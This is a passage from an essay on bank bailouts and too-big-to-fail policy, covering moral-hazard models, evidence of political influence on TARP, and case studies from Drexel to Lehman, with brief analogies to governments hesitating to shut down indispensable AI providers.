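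In a made-up example, two banks each have a 10% chance of failing. If they lend to different industries, their failures are independent, and if they lend to the same one, they always fail together. A bank that buys its failed rival gains $5 million, while the owners of a rescued bank keep $8 million. With different industries, each bank has a 9% chance of buying its rival and a 1% chance of a joint failure and rescue, worth $530,000 on average in total. With the same industry, each has a 10% chance of a joint failure and rescue, worth $800,000 on average. Both banks therefore choose the same industry, which makes joint failure ten times as likely.

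This incentive disappears if the government leaves the owners of rescued banks with less than $5 million. Unlike the incentive that works through creditors, it exists only if the owners keep something after the rescue. Acharya and Yorulmazer point out that the government can't always leave owners with so little, because owners with too small a share of the profits may stop caring whether the bank makes good loans. They also find that small banks have more reason to imitate large ones than the reverse, because a large bank can buy a small one that fails, but a small bank usually can't buy a large one.

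There is fairly good evidence that rescues depend on how other banks are doing. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite Brown and Dinc's study of 21 emerging markets in the 1990s, which found that governments were slower to close or take over a failing bank if the country's other banks were weak. The evidence that banks respond by copying each other is weaker. Jain and Gupta found that American regional banks followed 24 large banks into lending to developing countries before the debt crisis of 1982. But the regional banks might simply have trusted the larger banks' judgement, and Acharya and Yorulmazer concede that no direct evidence links rescue policy to such copying.

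Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, reach a similar result for interest rate cuts, a blunter kind of help. A central bank that cuts rates to help banks short of cash also makes borrowing cheaper for everyone else, including people with poor projects. Part of this harm is the same however many banks need help, so the central bank will accept it to help many banks but not one. A bank that relies on short-term borrowing is therefore fairly safe only if other banks do the same. They conclude that "It is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles." Breaking up large banks would not help in their model, because many small banks with the same exposure would need the same rescue. They favour limits on short-term debt instead.

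An AI provider's customers could face a similar choice. A hospital that keeps a second supplier ready pays for it every year. If few other customers do this, shutting down the main provider would be so disruptive that the government might not do it even if the provider's models were dangerous, and the hospital would have paid for a backup it never needed. If every hospital reasons this way, none will have a backup, and the government will have a good reason to hesitate. Ordinary outages give customers a separate reason to keep a backup, which should weaken this effect.

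### Constructive ambiguity

If nobody would believe a promise to refuse a rescue, and a promise to rescue would encourage risk, officials can decline to say what they will do. This policy, called constructive ambiguity, is meant to keep firms cautious by leaving them unsure who would be rescued. According to Stern and Feldman, its defenders think that governments cannot credibly commit to imposing losses on the creditors of important banks. They would settle for more supervision and more doubt about which banks and creditors might get help. Michael Mussa, then research director of the International Monetary Fund, was just as pessimistic about such commitments at a conference in 2000.

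The table uses the $20 billion rescue again, on the assumption that the chance of a crisis rises linearly from 5% when firms expect no rescue to 30% when they are certain of one.

| What firms expect | What the government does | Chance of a crisis | Average cost of each crisis | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain rescue | Always rescues | 30% | $20 billion | $6 billion |
| No rescue | Never rescues | 5% | $100 billion | $5 billion |
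| No rescue | Always rescues | 5% | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| Even chance of rescue | Always rescues | 17.5% | $20 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Even chance of rescue | Rescues half the time | 17.5% | $60 billion | $10.5 billion |

With these numbers, ambiguity lowers the expected cost only if the government is bluffing. If firms expect an even chance of rescue but the government always rescues them, the expected cost is $3.5 billion, less than under either policy that firms predict correctly. But firms learn from each rescue what the government really does, so the bluff probably won't last. If the government really did refuse half the time, the expected cost would be the highest of all, because crises would still be common and half of them would cost $100 billion.

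Lenders can also estimate the chance of a rescue from past bank failures. Acharya and Yorulmazer cite a survey by Goodhart and Schoenmaker of 104 bank failures in 24 countries during the 1980s and early 1990s. Authorities rescued 73 of the banks. A lender who knew nothing else would put the chance of rescue at 70%, and presumably higher for a large bank. If a bank has a 2% chance of failing in a year and its creditors would lose half their money without a rescue, they need to charge an extra 1% in interest when they expect no rescue. They need only 0.3% if the chance of rescue is 70%, and 0.1% if it is 90%.

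Countries that made no promise to protect deposits have not been especially safe. Hoggarth, Jackson and Nier compared banking crises across countries and found that those with unlimited deposit protection were the most likely to have one. Countries with no scheme came next, and most of them introduced blanket guarantees once a crisis began. Countries with explicit but limited protection had the fewest crises. Some governments may have adopted unlimited protection because their banks were already fragile, so the comparison does not prove that the guarantees caused the crises. Still, it gives little support to the idea that banks stay cautious when governments promise nothing. The Minneapolis Fed's *Thoughts on Designing Credible Policies after Financial Modernization* warned that governments might end up with constructive ambiguity by default, and that it could be costly.

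### What share prices and borrowing costs show

If investors value the expectation of rescue, a bank's shares should rise when investors learn that it is on the protected list. *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects* (O'Hara and Shaw, 1990) tested this using the Comptroller's 1984 testimony about the 11 largest banks. The paper used an event study, which measures a share's abnormal return, the difference between its return around an announcement and the return normally expected. Investors seem to have relied on a list of banks in the *Wall Street Journal*.

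*How Much Did Banks Pay to Become Too-Big-to-Fail* (Brewer and Jagtiani, 2011) reviews the study and reports that the banks investors thought too big to fail had an average abnormal return of 1.3% on the day. The median for other banks was -0.22%. The riskiest and very largest banks gained most, and banks just below the cutoff lost most.

A gain of 1.3% is small, and one day's prices for a handful of banks can reflect other news. But the gain measures only what investors learned that day, and they had already seen the FDIC protect all of Continental's general creditors. The pattern of gains across banks is more informative than their size, because the guarantee should be worth most to the riskiest banks. That pattern also weakens the argument that rescues give shareholders no reason to take risks. Shareholders may lose everything if their bank fails, but they gain from cheap funding while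 it survives.

Brewer and Jagtiani looked for the same advantage in mergers. If being too big to fail is valuable, a bank should pay extra for a purchase that makes it large enough. Using American bank mergers from 1991 to 2004, they estimated that buyers paid at least $15 billion extra in the eight deals that took them past $100 billion in assets. They acknowledge that the buyers may also have been paying for market power and political influence. They also review a study by Penas and Unal, which found that borrowing costs fell after mergers that brought a bank to the too-big-to-fail threshold or close to it, but changed little when the buyer was small or already above it. This pattern fits a benefit from reaching the threshold better than a benefit from size in general, though Penas and Unal attribute part of the fall to diversification.

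Studies disagree about how far the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which aimed to end bailouts in the United States, reduced investors' expectation of rescue. Balasubramnian and Cyree found that after the Act, too-big-to-fail banks' borrowing advantage on subordinated debt, which ranks behind a bank's other debts, shrank by 94%. But Allen, Cyree and colleagues found almost no reaction in the largest banks' share prices as officials developed rules against emergency lending to individual firms (*An Event Study Analysis of Too-Big-to-Fail After the Dodd-Frank Act*, 2018). When the first specific restriction appeared, shares fell at 11 of the 55 banks they studied, and eight of those 11 were among the smallest. They conclude that investors still expected the government to rescue the largest banks, though the results could also mean that investors had anticipated the rules. American Action Forum's *Reconsidering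 Too Big to Fail* finds potential weaknesses in the methods of all the studies it covers, and concludes that the Act reduced the expectation of rescue but did not eliminate it.

A smaller borrowing advantage does not by itself show that creditors have stopped expecting rescues, because the advantage also depends on how likely they think the bank is to fail. If creditors see a 2% chance of failure in a given year, a 50% loss if the bank fails without a rescue, and a 90% chance of rescue, the guarantee is worth 0.9% a year. If the chance of failure falls to 0.1%, the guarantee is worth 0.045%, which is 95% less, even though creditors still see a 90% chance of rescue.

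## The case that rescues serve political interests

In Chari and Kehoe's argument, a benevolent government breaks its promise because it wants to spare the public a costly bankruptcy. Other critics think officials are more self-interested, rescuing firms whose collapse would lose them votes, donations or friends and then describing the rescue as a defence against contagion.

Simon Johnson, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, made the best-known version of this argument in "The Quiet Coup", a 2009 article in *The Atlantic*. He claimed that "the finance industry has effectively captured our government", a situation he thought more typical of emerging markets (quoted in WBUR's *Are the Banks Running America*, 2009). He wrote that American financiers had made ever-larger gambles with the government's implicit backing, then used their influence to block reform after the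 collapse (quoted in Harper's *The Financial Crisis, the IMF and Karl Marx*, 2009).

Johnson traced much of this influence to what he called a belief system, according to the extracts in Arthur's *The economy's favorite children* (2009). That makes his argument hard to test. Officials will sincerely say that a bank's failure would be a disaster whether they have sound evidence of contagion or just believe that whatever is good for large banks is good for the country. Véron agreed in *Crony Capitalism In America?* (2009) that people had paid too little attention to capture. But he noted that every country has elites, and he doubted that attacking them would do much to end the crisis.

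The office of Neil Barofsky, special inspector general for the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the American bank rescue of 2008, found more concrete signs of pressure. *The Politics of Government Investment* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2011) cites the office's October 2009 report, which documented outside inquiries about applications from 56 unnamed firms. The Treasury had already restricted contact with lobbyists about applications in January 2009. An inquiry does not prove favouritism, since a member of Congress might ask about a local bank's application without affecting the decision.

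### Elections and the timing of bank failures

Elections offer a cleaner test, because the danger of contagion should not depend on the electoral calendar. Brown and Dinç (2005), in *The Politics of Bank Failures*, studied large private banks in 21 emerging markets in the 1990s. About a quarter of the banks failed over the seven years studied. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or withdraw its licence before an election than after one. The difference remained after Brown and Dinç controlled for the state of each bank and for economic conditions, which matter because a government might stimulate the economy before an election and so help weak banks survive.

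Liu and Ngo (2014) found a similar pattern in the United States, where bank failure was about 45% less likely in the year before an election for governor. The reduction was twice as large where the governor controlled both houses of the state legislature. States schedule these elections long in advance, so weak banks could not have influenced the dates. However, the pattern may not hold everywhere. SUERF's *Less Bank Failures Before Presidential Elections in Russia* describes its evidence as mixed.

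These studies show that governments delay closing banks, not that they rescue them permanently, but delay can still be expensive. For example, an insolvent bank might have $100 million of insured deposits and $95 million of assets, and lose another $1 million every month. Closing it now would cost the deposit insurer $5 million, while waiting a year would raise the cost to $17 million. The delay would spare the governor an embarrassing failure before the election, and banks across the country would pay the extra $12 million through their insurance premiums.

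### Who got capital in 2008 and 2009

Duchin and Sosyura tested whether politically connected firms were more likely to get money from the Capital Purchase Program, the part of TARP that invested $204.9 billion in 707 financial institutions. A firm sent a two-page application to its regulator. If the first review went well, the regulator forwarded the application to the Treasury, which made the final decision. The government did not publish the applications, so Duchin and Sosyura searched company filings and press releases and sometimes telephoned the firms. They found out whether 537 of the 600 eligible public firms had applied.

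They then left out eight of the largest recipients, such as Citigroup and JPMorgan, which the government might have funded regardless of their connections. Of the remaining 529 firms, 424 applied and officials approved 337. The table compares approval rates for connected and unconnected applicants.

| Type of connection | Approved without it | Approved with it |
|---|---|---|
| A director who had worked at the Treasury, the firm's regulator or Congress | 76.6% | 86.0% |
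| A local representative on a key House finance subcommittee | 77.6% | 85.3% |
| Relevant lobbying | 79.3% | 91.7% |
| Overall index, lowest quarter against highest | 74.1% | 87.5% |

Duchin and Sosyura controlled for size, financial condition and other factors, since connected banks might have been larger or healthier. They found that a director from the Treasury or a bank regulator raised the chance of approval by 9.1 percentage points, and a representative on a key committee raised it by 6.3 points. The results were similar when they compared firms of the same size in the same state, and when they allowed for an estimate of how much each firm added to the risk of the financial system.

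They also checked connections that should not have helped. Some firms had a director with the right background in 2006–07 but not during the program, and others had donated to candidates who challenged sitting members in 2008 and lost. These connections had little effect, which makes it less likely that regulators favored connected firms for some other trait.

Investments in connected firms did worse than the others. This counts against a more innocent explanation, that connections help officials learn which firms are sound, because those investments should then have done better. After the program, the quarterly return on assets of the best-connected 25% of recipients fell by 0.2 percentage points relative to the least connected 25%, a large drop given that the median firm in the sample had been earning 0.53%. The two groups had performed about equally well before the investments. *Corporate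 Lobbying, Political Connections, and the Bailout of Banks* also finds that politically engaged banks were more likely to receive TARP money.

This is good evidence that connections influenced how officials distributed the money, but much weaker evidence about why they created the program. Officials approved almost three quarters of even the least connected applicants, and the median firm in the sample had only $1.1 billion of assets, so few of these firms can have been indispensable. Dropping the eight giants made the comparison fairer, but as a result it doesn't show whether politics or fear of contagion saved Citigroup.

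### Overt and covert rescues

Researchers studying TARP can count the money the government provided, but Block (1992), in *Overt and Covert Bailouts*, defines a bailout more broadly, as any government help intended to keep a financially troubled enterprise from failing. Overt bailouts include direct aid, loans and guarantees. Covert bailouts include tax relief, looser rules and protection from competitors, which don't require the government to hand over money.

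Block's examples come from several industries. In 1981 Congress gave steel companies more time to meet clean-air standards because the industry was in distress. Antitrust officials may allow a merger they would otherwise oppose if one of the companies is failing. A 1981 tax law helped unprofitable companies benefit from tax deductions on their equipment that they couldn't use themselves. A company could sell the equipment on paper to a profitable firm, which took the deductions, and lease it back at a reduced rent. Chrysler, which already had federal loan guarantees, reported gains of $68.3 million from such deals over three years.

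The cost of an overt rescue eventually becomes fairly clear. Chrysler repaid all $1.2 billion of its guaranteed loans, and the government made $311.1 million by selling the rights to buy Chrysler stock it had taken as protection. A covert rescue burdens people who may not know it. If an import quota raises the price of steel by $20 a ton and domestic buyers use 50 million tons a year, they pay an extra $1 billion, none of which appears in the federal budget. When the government relaxes a pollution rule, the harm falls on people who live near the steel mill and is even harder to measure in dollars.

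It can also be unclear whether a measure was a rescue. In 1970 Congress exempted some agreements between struggling newspapers from antitrust law and said it aimed to preserve an independent press. Block counts this as a bailout because Congress kept the newspapers alive deliberately, but someone else could reasonably leave it out. The same difficulty applies to claims that AI companies already receive covert support.

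Block (2010), in *Measuring the True Cost of Government Bailout*, writes that federal agencies use inconsistent accounting methods even for their own bailout programs. She expects indirect rescues to continue even if Congress abolishes overt ones. Her examples from after 2008, in Washington University in St. Louis' *Businesses still benefitting from hidden federal bailouts*, include expanded tax credits and more generous readings of tax rules. Counting only loans and guarantees could therefore make rescues seem rarer when they had only become less visible.

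### The vote of 29 September 2008

Politicians have good reason to prefer covert help, because voters may hate open rescues. Senator Barbara Boxer's office received nearly 17,000 e-mails about the proposed bank rescue in September 2008, almost all opposed, according to *A Framework for Bailout Regulation* (2016). The House of Representatives voted the bill down on 29 September, five weeks before a general election, and share prices fell sharply that day. Calomiris and Khan (2015), in *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions*, write that the market's reaction weakened some of the resistance in Congress. By 3 October both houses had passed the rescue and President Bush had signed it. The law allowed up to $700 billion of assistance at any one time.

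People who think governments rescue firms to prevent contagion can point out that many members of Congress first voted as their constituents wanted, and that Congress changed course only when the danger became hard to deny. A politician who cared only about re-election had little reason to support such an unpopular bill. Critics reply that Congress changed course because investors lost money, despite thousands of angry e-mails. The fall in share prices was both a warning about the economy and a direct loss for wealthy shareholders, donors and ordinary people with retirement savings, so the reversal fits either account. It would be more useful to know whether the members who switched came from districts with more to lose or had received more money from banks.

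The episode counts against the simple idea that politicians rescue firms to win votes, but it barely weakens Johnson's version, in which influence works through money and shared beliefs. It also doesn't contradict the studies of elections. Few voters notice when a regulator leaves a failing bank open, but the $700 billion rescue bill drew wide attention. An approaching election can discourage officials both from closing a local bank and from openly bailing out a national one.

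### How banks gained by doing nothing

Banks may also benefit from a rescue without lobbying for it. In *The Power of Inaction* (2014), the political scientist Cornelia Woll compared the 2008 bank rescues in six countries. She likened the negotiations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, but both do far worse if neither swerves.

To see how this helps banks, suppose a financial collapse would cost the public $100 billion and the healthy banks $50 billion, while a rescue would cost $20 billion. Either side would rather pay for the whole rescue than suffer the collapse. If the banks fail to organize a joint offer, the government has to pay the $20 billion itself. Each bank can foresee this, so it has little reason to help organize an offer. In 1998, by contrast, 14 firms agreed to put their own money into Long-Term Capital.

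Woll (2016), in *A Symposium on Financial Power*, summarizes the rescues in the six countries. The American and German governments pressed their banks to contribute collectively, but the banks refused to organize. The British and Irish governments neither pressed for a joint response nor got one. In France and Denmark, banks and officials designed the rescue together, and the private sector contributed substantially. Woll does not claim that these differences alone determined the final cost, because a government that pays for everything can still recover much of its money if the economy improves or its investments do well.

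Jensen (2016), in *Comment on The Power of Inaction by Cornelia Woll*, thinks the banks' capacity to organize matters less than Woll suggests. He thinks it is enough to know whether a country's largest banks were relatively stable, presumably because a bank that needs no help can walk away from the negotiations. He also points to cases in the United States and Germany where the government itself tried inaction. The banks' advantage may not last, since Woll reports in *Bank Rescue Schemes in Continental Europe* (2014) that the German government responded to the unequal bargain by tightening bank regulation.

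If Woll is right, political power and fear of contagion are not really rival explanations in these cases. The banks could wait only because the government feared what would happen if nobody acted.

### Telling political motive from fear of contagion

Large firms tend to have many creditors, employees and lobbyists, so fear of contagion and political interest both predict that governments will rescue them. If both explanations put a particular large bank's chance of rescue at 90%, its rescue doesn't favor either one. The rescue of a small bank with a well-connected board is more informative. Its chance of rescue might be 5% if the government acts out of fear of contagion and 40% if it acts out of political interest. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should then, after seeing the rescue, put the chance that politics was behind it at about 89%.

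Refusals to rescue firms are informative for the same reason. Block notes that the government let Drexel Burnham Lambert, a major securities firm, go bankrupt in 1990, and that the Federal Aviation Administration opposed direct aid to airlines in 1991. Airlines employ people in many congressional districts, so a government that cared mainly about jobs would have been tempted to help.

Who escapes losses also helps show why a government stepped in. An official who fears contagion needs to protect the creditors whose losses would spread, but has no reason to spare the owners. Continental's rescue mostly fits this pattern, because it protected general creditors far better than shareholders. The 2009 rescue of the American carmakers is harder to explain by financial contagion alone, because it was partly designed to keep factories open.

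Secrecy is a weaker clue to motive. A guarantee can stop a run only if creditors know about it, so secret help for a firm during a run suggests a motive other than stopping the run. But before a run begins, officials may hide their support to avoid starting one.

For AI, the most useful comparison would be between two providers with equally dangerous models. Hospitals and banks would rely on both equally, but only one provider would have political connections. If officials ordered only the unconnected provider to withdraw its model, dependence could not explain the difference.

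## The case that indispensable firms can be wound down

Stern and Feldman thought people would believe a refusal to rescue only if the government had first made failure less damaging. Others think some large firms can already fail without much harm, so officials have more choice than they claim. Richard Breeden took this view as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities firms. In *Opening Statement*, Breeden (1993) said the SEC could liquidate even a very large brokerage, so nobody needed to consider public support for one. He added that letting firms fail disciplined the market better than regulators could. His evidence was the collapse of Drexel Burnham Lambert.

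### Drexel Burnham Lambert, 1990

According to Herring's *A Brief Summary of the Demise of Drexel Burnham*, Drexel was the most profitable investment bank on Wall Street in the mid-1980s. It specialized in junk bonds, the high-interest debt of risky companies. In March 1989 it pleaded guilty to six felonies and agreed to pay $650 million. It ended that year with $28 billion in assets and $836 million in equity, so a 3% fall in the value of its assets would have made it insolvent.

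Drexel ran out of cash first. It relied on commercial paper, short-term debt that it had to keep renewing. In January 1990 it could not renew this debt, and Citibank cut off its credit line, as Stories.Finance's *Unwinding Drexel's Swap Dealer After Bankruptcy* recounts. Drexel then moved cash from its regulated brokerage to the parent company until the SEC made it stop. The parent filed for bankruptcy on 13 February, after defaults on about $100 million of loans.

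Officials from the Federal Reserve, the Treasury and the SEC worked privately to keep Drexel's problems from spreading to other Wall Street firms. *Central Banking and Bank Supervision in the United States* (Bernanke 2007) explains that other firms had become less willing to trade with Drexel, which made it hard to close its positions. A firm that delivers bonds to a failing partner may never receive the money. The Federal Reserve supervised the main clearing banks, which handle payments between traders, and resolved their concerns so that the trades could go through. The Bank of England also helped. Neither central bank risked public money or supported the prices of Drexel's securities, according to Herring. The Dow Jones average rose on the day of the bankruptcy. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Chief Calls Markets Strong* reports that Breeden told the Senate Drexel's $28 billion business had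 shrunk by about 75% within weeks.

Breeden said that neither the public nor the brokerage's customers lost anything. He gave much of the credit to the SEC's net capital rule, which generally gave no value to assets that a brokerage could not sell quickly. Suppose a brokerage has $1,000 million of easily sold securities, $100 million of other assets and $950 million of debts. Ordinary accounts would show $150 million of capital, but only $50 million would count under the rule. If the firm failed, the regulator could sell the securities and pay everyone without finding a buyer for the other assets.

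Creditors of the parent company had no such protection. The SEC claimed to be the largest of them. Drexel still owed $150 million to a fund for people suing over its crimes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Seeks a Role in Proceedings on Drexel Bankruptcy* (1990). Breeden also acknowledged that the capital rule had led firms to move swaps and similar contracts into less regulated affiliates. The rule made brokerages easier to close but moved some of the risk into affiliates that might be harder to close.

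### Barings, 1995

Barings was the oldest merchant bank in London and had about 4,000 employees. In February 1995 it discovered huge losses at its Singapore subsidiary, where the trader Nick Leeson had made unauthorized bets on the Japanese markets. The Bank of England spent a weekend trying to arrange a private rescue. Nobody would take on Barings, because the trades were still open and, according to Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank*, their total cost was unknown. The Bank of England would not cover that cost. On Sunday 26 February administrators took control of the parent company and several of its subsidiaries, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995).

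Leeson had used futures, contracts whose losses keep growing as long as prices move the wrong way. If a bank has bet £4 billion that shares will rise, it loses £40 million for every 1% they fall. Selling the contracts stops the losses, but selling so many at once can push the price down further. According to The Independent's *Barings dealer's £1m boast*, Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told Parliament that Barings had lost more than £600 million by the end of the previous week and faced "further unquantifiable losses". According to Human Factors 101, the loss was £827 million on Monday and £927 million once all the trades were closed, so a rescuer who had put in £600 million on Sunday would have been about £300 million short.

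In the rescue test, uncertainty about the chance of contagion can favour a rescue, but uncertainty about the rescue's cost counts against one. If contagion would cost £20 billion, a £600 million rescue is worth it when the chance of contagion is above 3%. If the rescue ends up costing £2 billion, the chance has to be above 10%. An official who guarantees losses without a limit can't know which threshold applies.

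Shares in Tokyo fell by nearly 4% on the Monday, but no wider banking crisis followed. About a week later the Dutch bank ING bought Barings for £1 and took on its debts. Shareholders lost their whole investment, while depositors kept their money. The official inquiry blamed one person's unauthorized trading, so depositors probably had little reason to suspect other banks.

### Washington Mutual, 2008

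Washington Mutual was far larger, with $307 billion of assets and $188 billion of deposits in June 2008. It had lent heavily to American homebuyers, many of whom had fallen behind on their payments. On 15 September Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and over the next ten days Washington Mutual's depositors withdrew $16.7 billion. Its regulator closed it on 25 September, in what remains the largest bank failure in American history.

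The FDIC took over as receiver and immediately sold Washington Mutual to JPMorgan Chase for $1.9 billion. JPMorgan already knew a good deal about the bank because it had tried to buy it that spring. The branches opened as usual the next morning. Depositors kept all their money, including deposits above the insured limit, and the deposit insurance fund paid nothing. JPMorgan did not take on the bank's unsecured bonds, whose holders were left with claims on the receivership and lost heavily. The shareholders lost everything.

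The sale may have hurt Wachovia, a larger bank with many risky mortgages of its own. Its creditors had just seen that the government would let a big bank's bondholders take losses. The day after Washington Mutual closed, Wachovia's shares fell 27% and depositors withdrew billions of dollars. By the following Monday, regulators had arranged to sell Wachovia to Citigroup with government support, though Wells Fargo later bought it without that support. Timothy Geithner, who then ran the New York Fed, argued afterwards that imposing losses on Washington Mutual's bondholders had made the panic worse. Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC, defended the decision.

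Geithner's argument is plausible, because the timing fits and Wachovia's creditors had a clear reason to be afraid. But Lehman had failed less than two weeks earlier and Congress was still arguing about the bank rescue bill, so Wachovia might have run short of cash that month anyway. Closing Washington Mutual cost the insurance fund nothing, but if Geithner was right, the total cost was much higher because it included some of the damage to Wachovia.

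### Carillion, 2018

Carillion, a British construction and services company, maintained prisons and military bases, provided services to schools and hospitals, and had about 420 public sector contracts. It employed around 18,200 people in Britain, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's handling of the collapse of Carillion* (2018). In July 2017 it announced that it expected to lose £845 million on its contracts, and by November the figure was about £1.1 billion.

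In December, Carillion's main lenders refused further short-term funding unless the company also asked the government for help. By mid-January Carillion was asking for £223 million to last until April, made up of £160 million in loans or guarantees and £63 million in delayed taxes. It warned that insolvency would be very disorderly and could threaten "even the physical safety of workers and the public".

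The Cabinet Office, which managed the government's relationship with Carillion, roughly estimated the cost of each option. Selling parts of the company beforehand might have cost almost nothing but would have taken months. Temporary loans and tax deferrals would put £233–267 million at risk. Liquidating Carillion while paying to keep its services going would cost £314–374 million, and liquidating it with no extra funding would cost £658–678 million.

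The estimated cost of temporary support was lower than that of a funded liquidation, but it left out what the government would pay if Carillion failed later. At the middle of each range, support would cost nothing if Carillion repaid it. If Carillion failed anyway, the government could lose £250 million and then pay another £344 million for the liquidation, or £594 million in total. Support is therefore cheaper on average only if the chance of later failure is below 58%. Officials had little confidence in Carillion's business plan, expected the company to ask for more money, and worried about the precedent.

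On 14 January the government refused. The lenders then refused too, and Carillion's directors applied for liquidation the next day. Woll described similar games of chicken between governments and banks in 2008, but this time the government did not back down.

The court put the Official Receiver, an employee of the government's Insolvency Service, in charge of liquidating Carillion. The Cabinet Office gave him £150 million to keep services going, told Carillion's staff to come to work as usual and promised to pay them. The Cabinet Office found almost no disruption to services. The Insolvency Service said this was the first time a public limited company had continued to trade while being wound up.

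In June 2018 the National Audit Office put the government's loss on Carillion's liquidation at £148 million, less than half the original estimate. That excluded a 20% surcharge some public bodies had paid for services, and what customers would spend on replacing Carillion. By the end of May, 11,638 workers, or 64% of the company's British workforce, had moved to new employers with their contracts. By August, 13,945 had moved, or 76%, and another 2,787 had lost their jobs, according to The Construction Index (2018).

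Others lost more. Carillion's pension schemes were entering a national compensation fund, which paid members who had not yet retired 90% of their pensions. The liquidation left about 11,600 direct subcontractors unpaid for some of their work. Construction stopped at two large hospitals, in Liverpool and near Birmingham, that were already behind schedule. They opened years late, in 2022 and 2024. Keeping cleaners and caterers at work was much easier than finding a builder willing to take over an unfinished hospital with structural faults.

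### What made these failures bearable

| Firm | Buyer | Warning before failure | How the activities separated | Markets at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexel | None for the whole group | About a week for the Federal Reserve | Regulated subsidiaries were solvent | Calm |
| Barings | ING, about a week after the failure | A few days | Traders could close the contracts and ING could buy the rest | Fairly calm |
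| Washington Mutual | JPMorgan, at once | Months | The bank moved to JPMorgan without its unsecured bonds | Panic |
| Carillion | None for the whole company | About six months | New suppliers took over one contract at a time | Calm |

Only separability was present in all four cases. Drexel and Carillion had no single buyer, and Barings found one only after it had failed, when the loss was clearer. One of the four firms failed during a panic, so calm markets were not essential either, but its failure also seems the most likely to have hurt another bank.

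The government had six months' warning of Carillion's collapse, which helped it prepare, but less than one might expect. The Cabinet Office began planning in July 2017 without a complete list of the company's public contracts. It eventually received contingency plans from 26 public bodies, 16 of which gave no cost for their preferred option. In December it decided not to give Carillion its highest risk rating, because doing so might unnerve lenders and bring on the collapse. It kept its planning secret for much the same reason. Officials would avoid this problem if they required plans from every major supplier in good times, when a request would not suggest that the supplier was in trouble.

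Some of Carillion's customers had used their contracts to prepare for its failure. Carillion announced eight new contracts and contract changes after its first warning of losses, and seven of them obliged a partner company to finish the work if Carillion failed. A hospital that relies on an AI provider could similarly pay another company to take over if the provider failed, as long as the two companies did not use the same model.

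### Were these the safer firms?

Officials usually let a firm fail when they expect the damage to be small, so the failures they allow may look harmless even if many of those they prevent would have been disastrous.

Suppose 100 large firms get into trouble, and 20 of them would cause a crisis if they closed. Officials judge each firm correctly 90% of the time, and rescue those they think are dangerous. They let 74 firms fail, and only two of those failures cause a crisis. Someone who looked only at these 74 would conclude that large firms can fail safely 97% of the time. Yet 18 of the 26 rescued firms, or 69%, would have caused a crisis if they had closed.

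Drexel fits this objection well. Greenspan told Congress that officials had never seriously considered rescuing it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How Times Have Changed*. He also said that the calm afterwards supported their judgement that its failure posed no "undue risks" to the financial system. Herring thinks the failure could have gone worse. Drexel's regulated subsidiaries were visibly solvent, its traders were not under suspicion and agreed to close their positions, and other firms trusted the two central banks to act as impartial intermediaries.

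The objection is weaker for Barings, because officials tried to arrange a rescue. They failed because nobody could put a limit on the losses, a reason that has little to do with how far the failure would spread. The Cabinet Office refused to help Carillion largely because it distrusted the company's plans, although it also considered the effect on other contractors. Washington Mutual's regulator closed it during a panic, when officials had good reason to fear contagion. These three cases are better evidence than Drexel that a government can close a firm it would have preferred not to lose. But Barings was small and Carillion was not a bank, so only Washington Mutual is useful evidence about closing a very large financial firm.

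Firms of the same kind can also become harder to close over time. Herring describes how investment banks, including Lehman, changed after Drexel failed. They held more assets that were hard to sell, operated in more countries and borrowed more relative to their capital. They also relied more on repos, which are short-term loans secured on securities. Repo lending rose from 13% of federally insured deposits in 1990 to 60% in 2007, and two-thirds of it came up for renewal every night.

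## Lehman and AIG, one failure and one rescue in the same week

Lehman Brothers relied heavily on repos and had borrowed more than $200 billion through them in early 2008. Its losses on large property investments made lenders nervous, and in the second week of September they stopped renewing the loans. The government let Lehman go bankrupt the following Monday, and on Tuesday the Federal Reserve agreed to lend $85 billion to American International Group (AIG), the largest American insurer. Most arguments about whether an indispensable firm can safely fail cite these events.

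| September 2008 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 12 | Lehman has almost no cash left. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson goes to New York to look for a buyer. |
| Sunday 14 | A sale to the British bank Barclays falls through. The New York Fed tells Lehman to file for bankruptcy. |
| Monday 15 | Lehman files before dawn. Three rating agencies downgrade AIG. |
| Tuesday 16 | The Reserve Primary Fund reports a loss on Lehman's debt. The Fed rescues AIG. |
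| Friday 19 | The Treasury guarantees money market funds and announces a plan to buy troubled assets. |
| Tuesday 23 | Paulson and the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, ask the Senate to support a $700 billion program. |

### How Lehman's failure spread

The clearest damage came through money market funds, which pool investors' cash and lend it for short periods. Investors treat the shares as cash because they expect to redeem each one for exactly a dollar. The Reserve Primary Fund held $62 billion in assets, including $785 million of Lehman's commercial paper, according to the FDIC's study of Lehman's failure (2011). Even if that paper had become worthless, the fund would have lost less than 1.3% of its assets.

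But anyone who redeemed early would get a full dollar and leave the loss to the others. Investors asked for about $40 billion within two days. If the fund had paid all of it at full price, the whole loss would have fallen on the remaining $22 billion, reducing it by about 3.6%. The fund had to sell securities quickly, which lowered their prices, and on 16 September it said its shares were worth 97 cents. By the end of the week, investors had withdrawn about $310 billion from American money market funds, 15% of the funds' assets. Companies that borrowed from these funds to pay wages and suppliers then struggled to renew their loans. The Treasury's guarantee stopped the run.

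Hedge funds had left securities with Lehman's London brokerage, which could often pledge them as collateral for its own borrowing. When the brokerage went into administration, the administrators had to work out who owned what, and some clients waited years for their property. This gave hedge funds a reason to move their accounts at other investment banks. A clearing organization in New York caused a similar problem on a smaller scale when it reversed transfers that Lehman's brokerage there had already made, trapping $468 million of customers' assets until a court restored the transfers in February 2009.

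Credit default swaps on Lehman's own debt did less harm than people feared. A credit default swap pays the buyer if a named borrower or security defaults. Some commentators expected the sellers to owe as much as $400 billion, but only about $5.2 billion changed hands when the traders settled in October, because most of them had both bought and sold protection. A bank that had sold protection on $1 billion of Lehman's debt and bought it on $950 million had to pay out on only $50 million.

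### Did the failure cause the panic?

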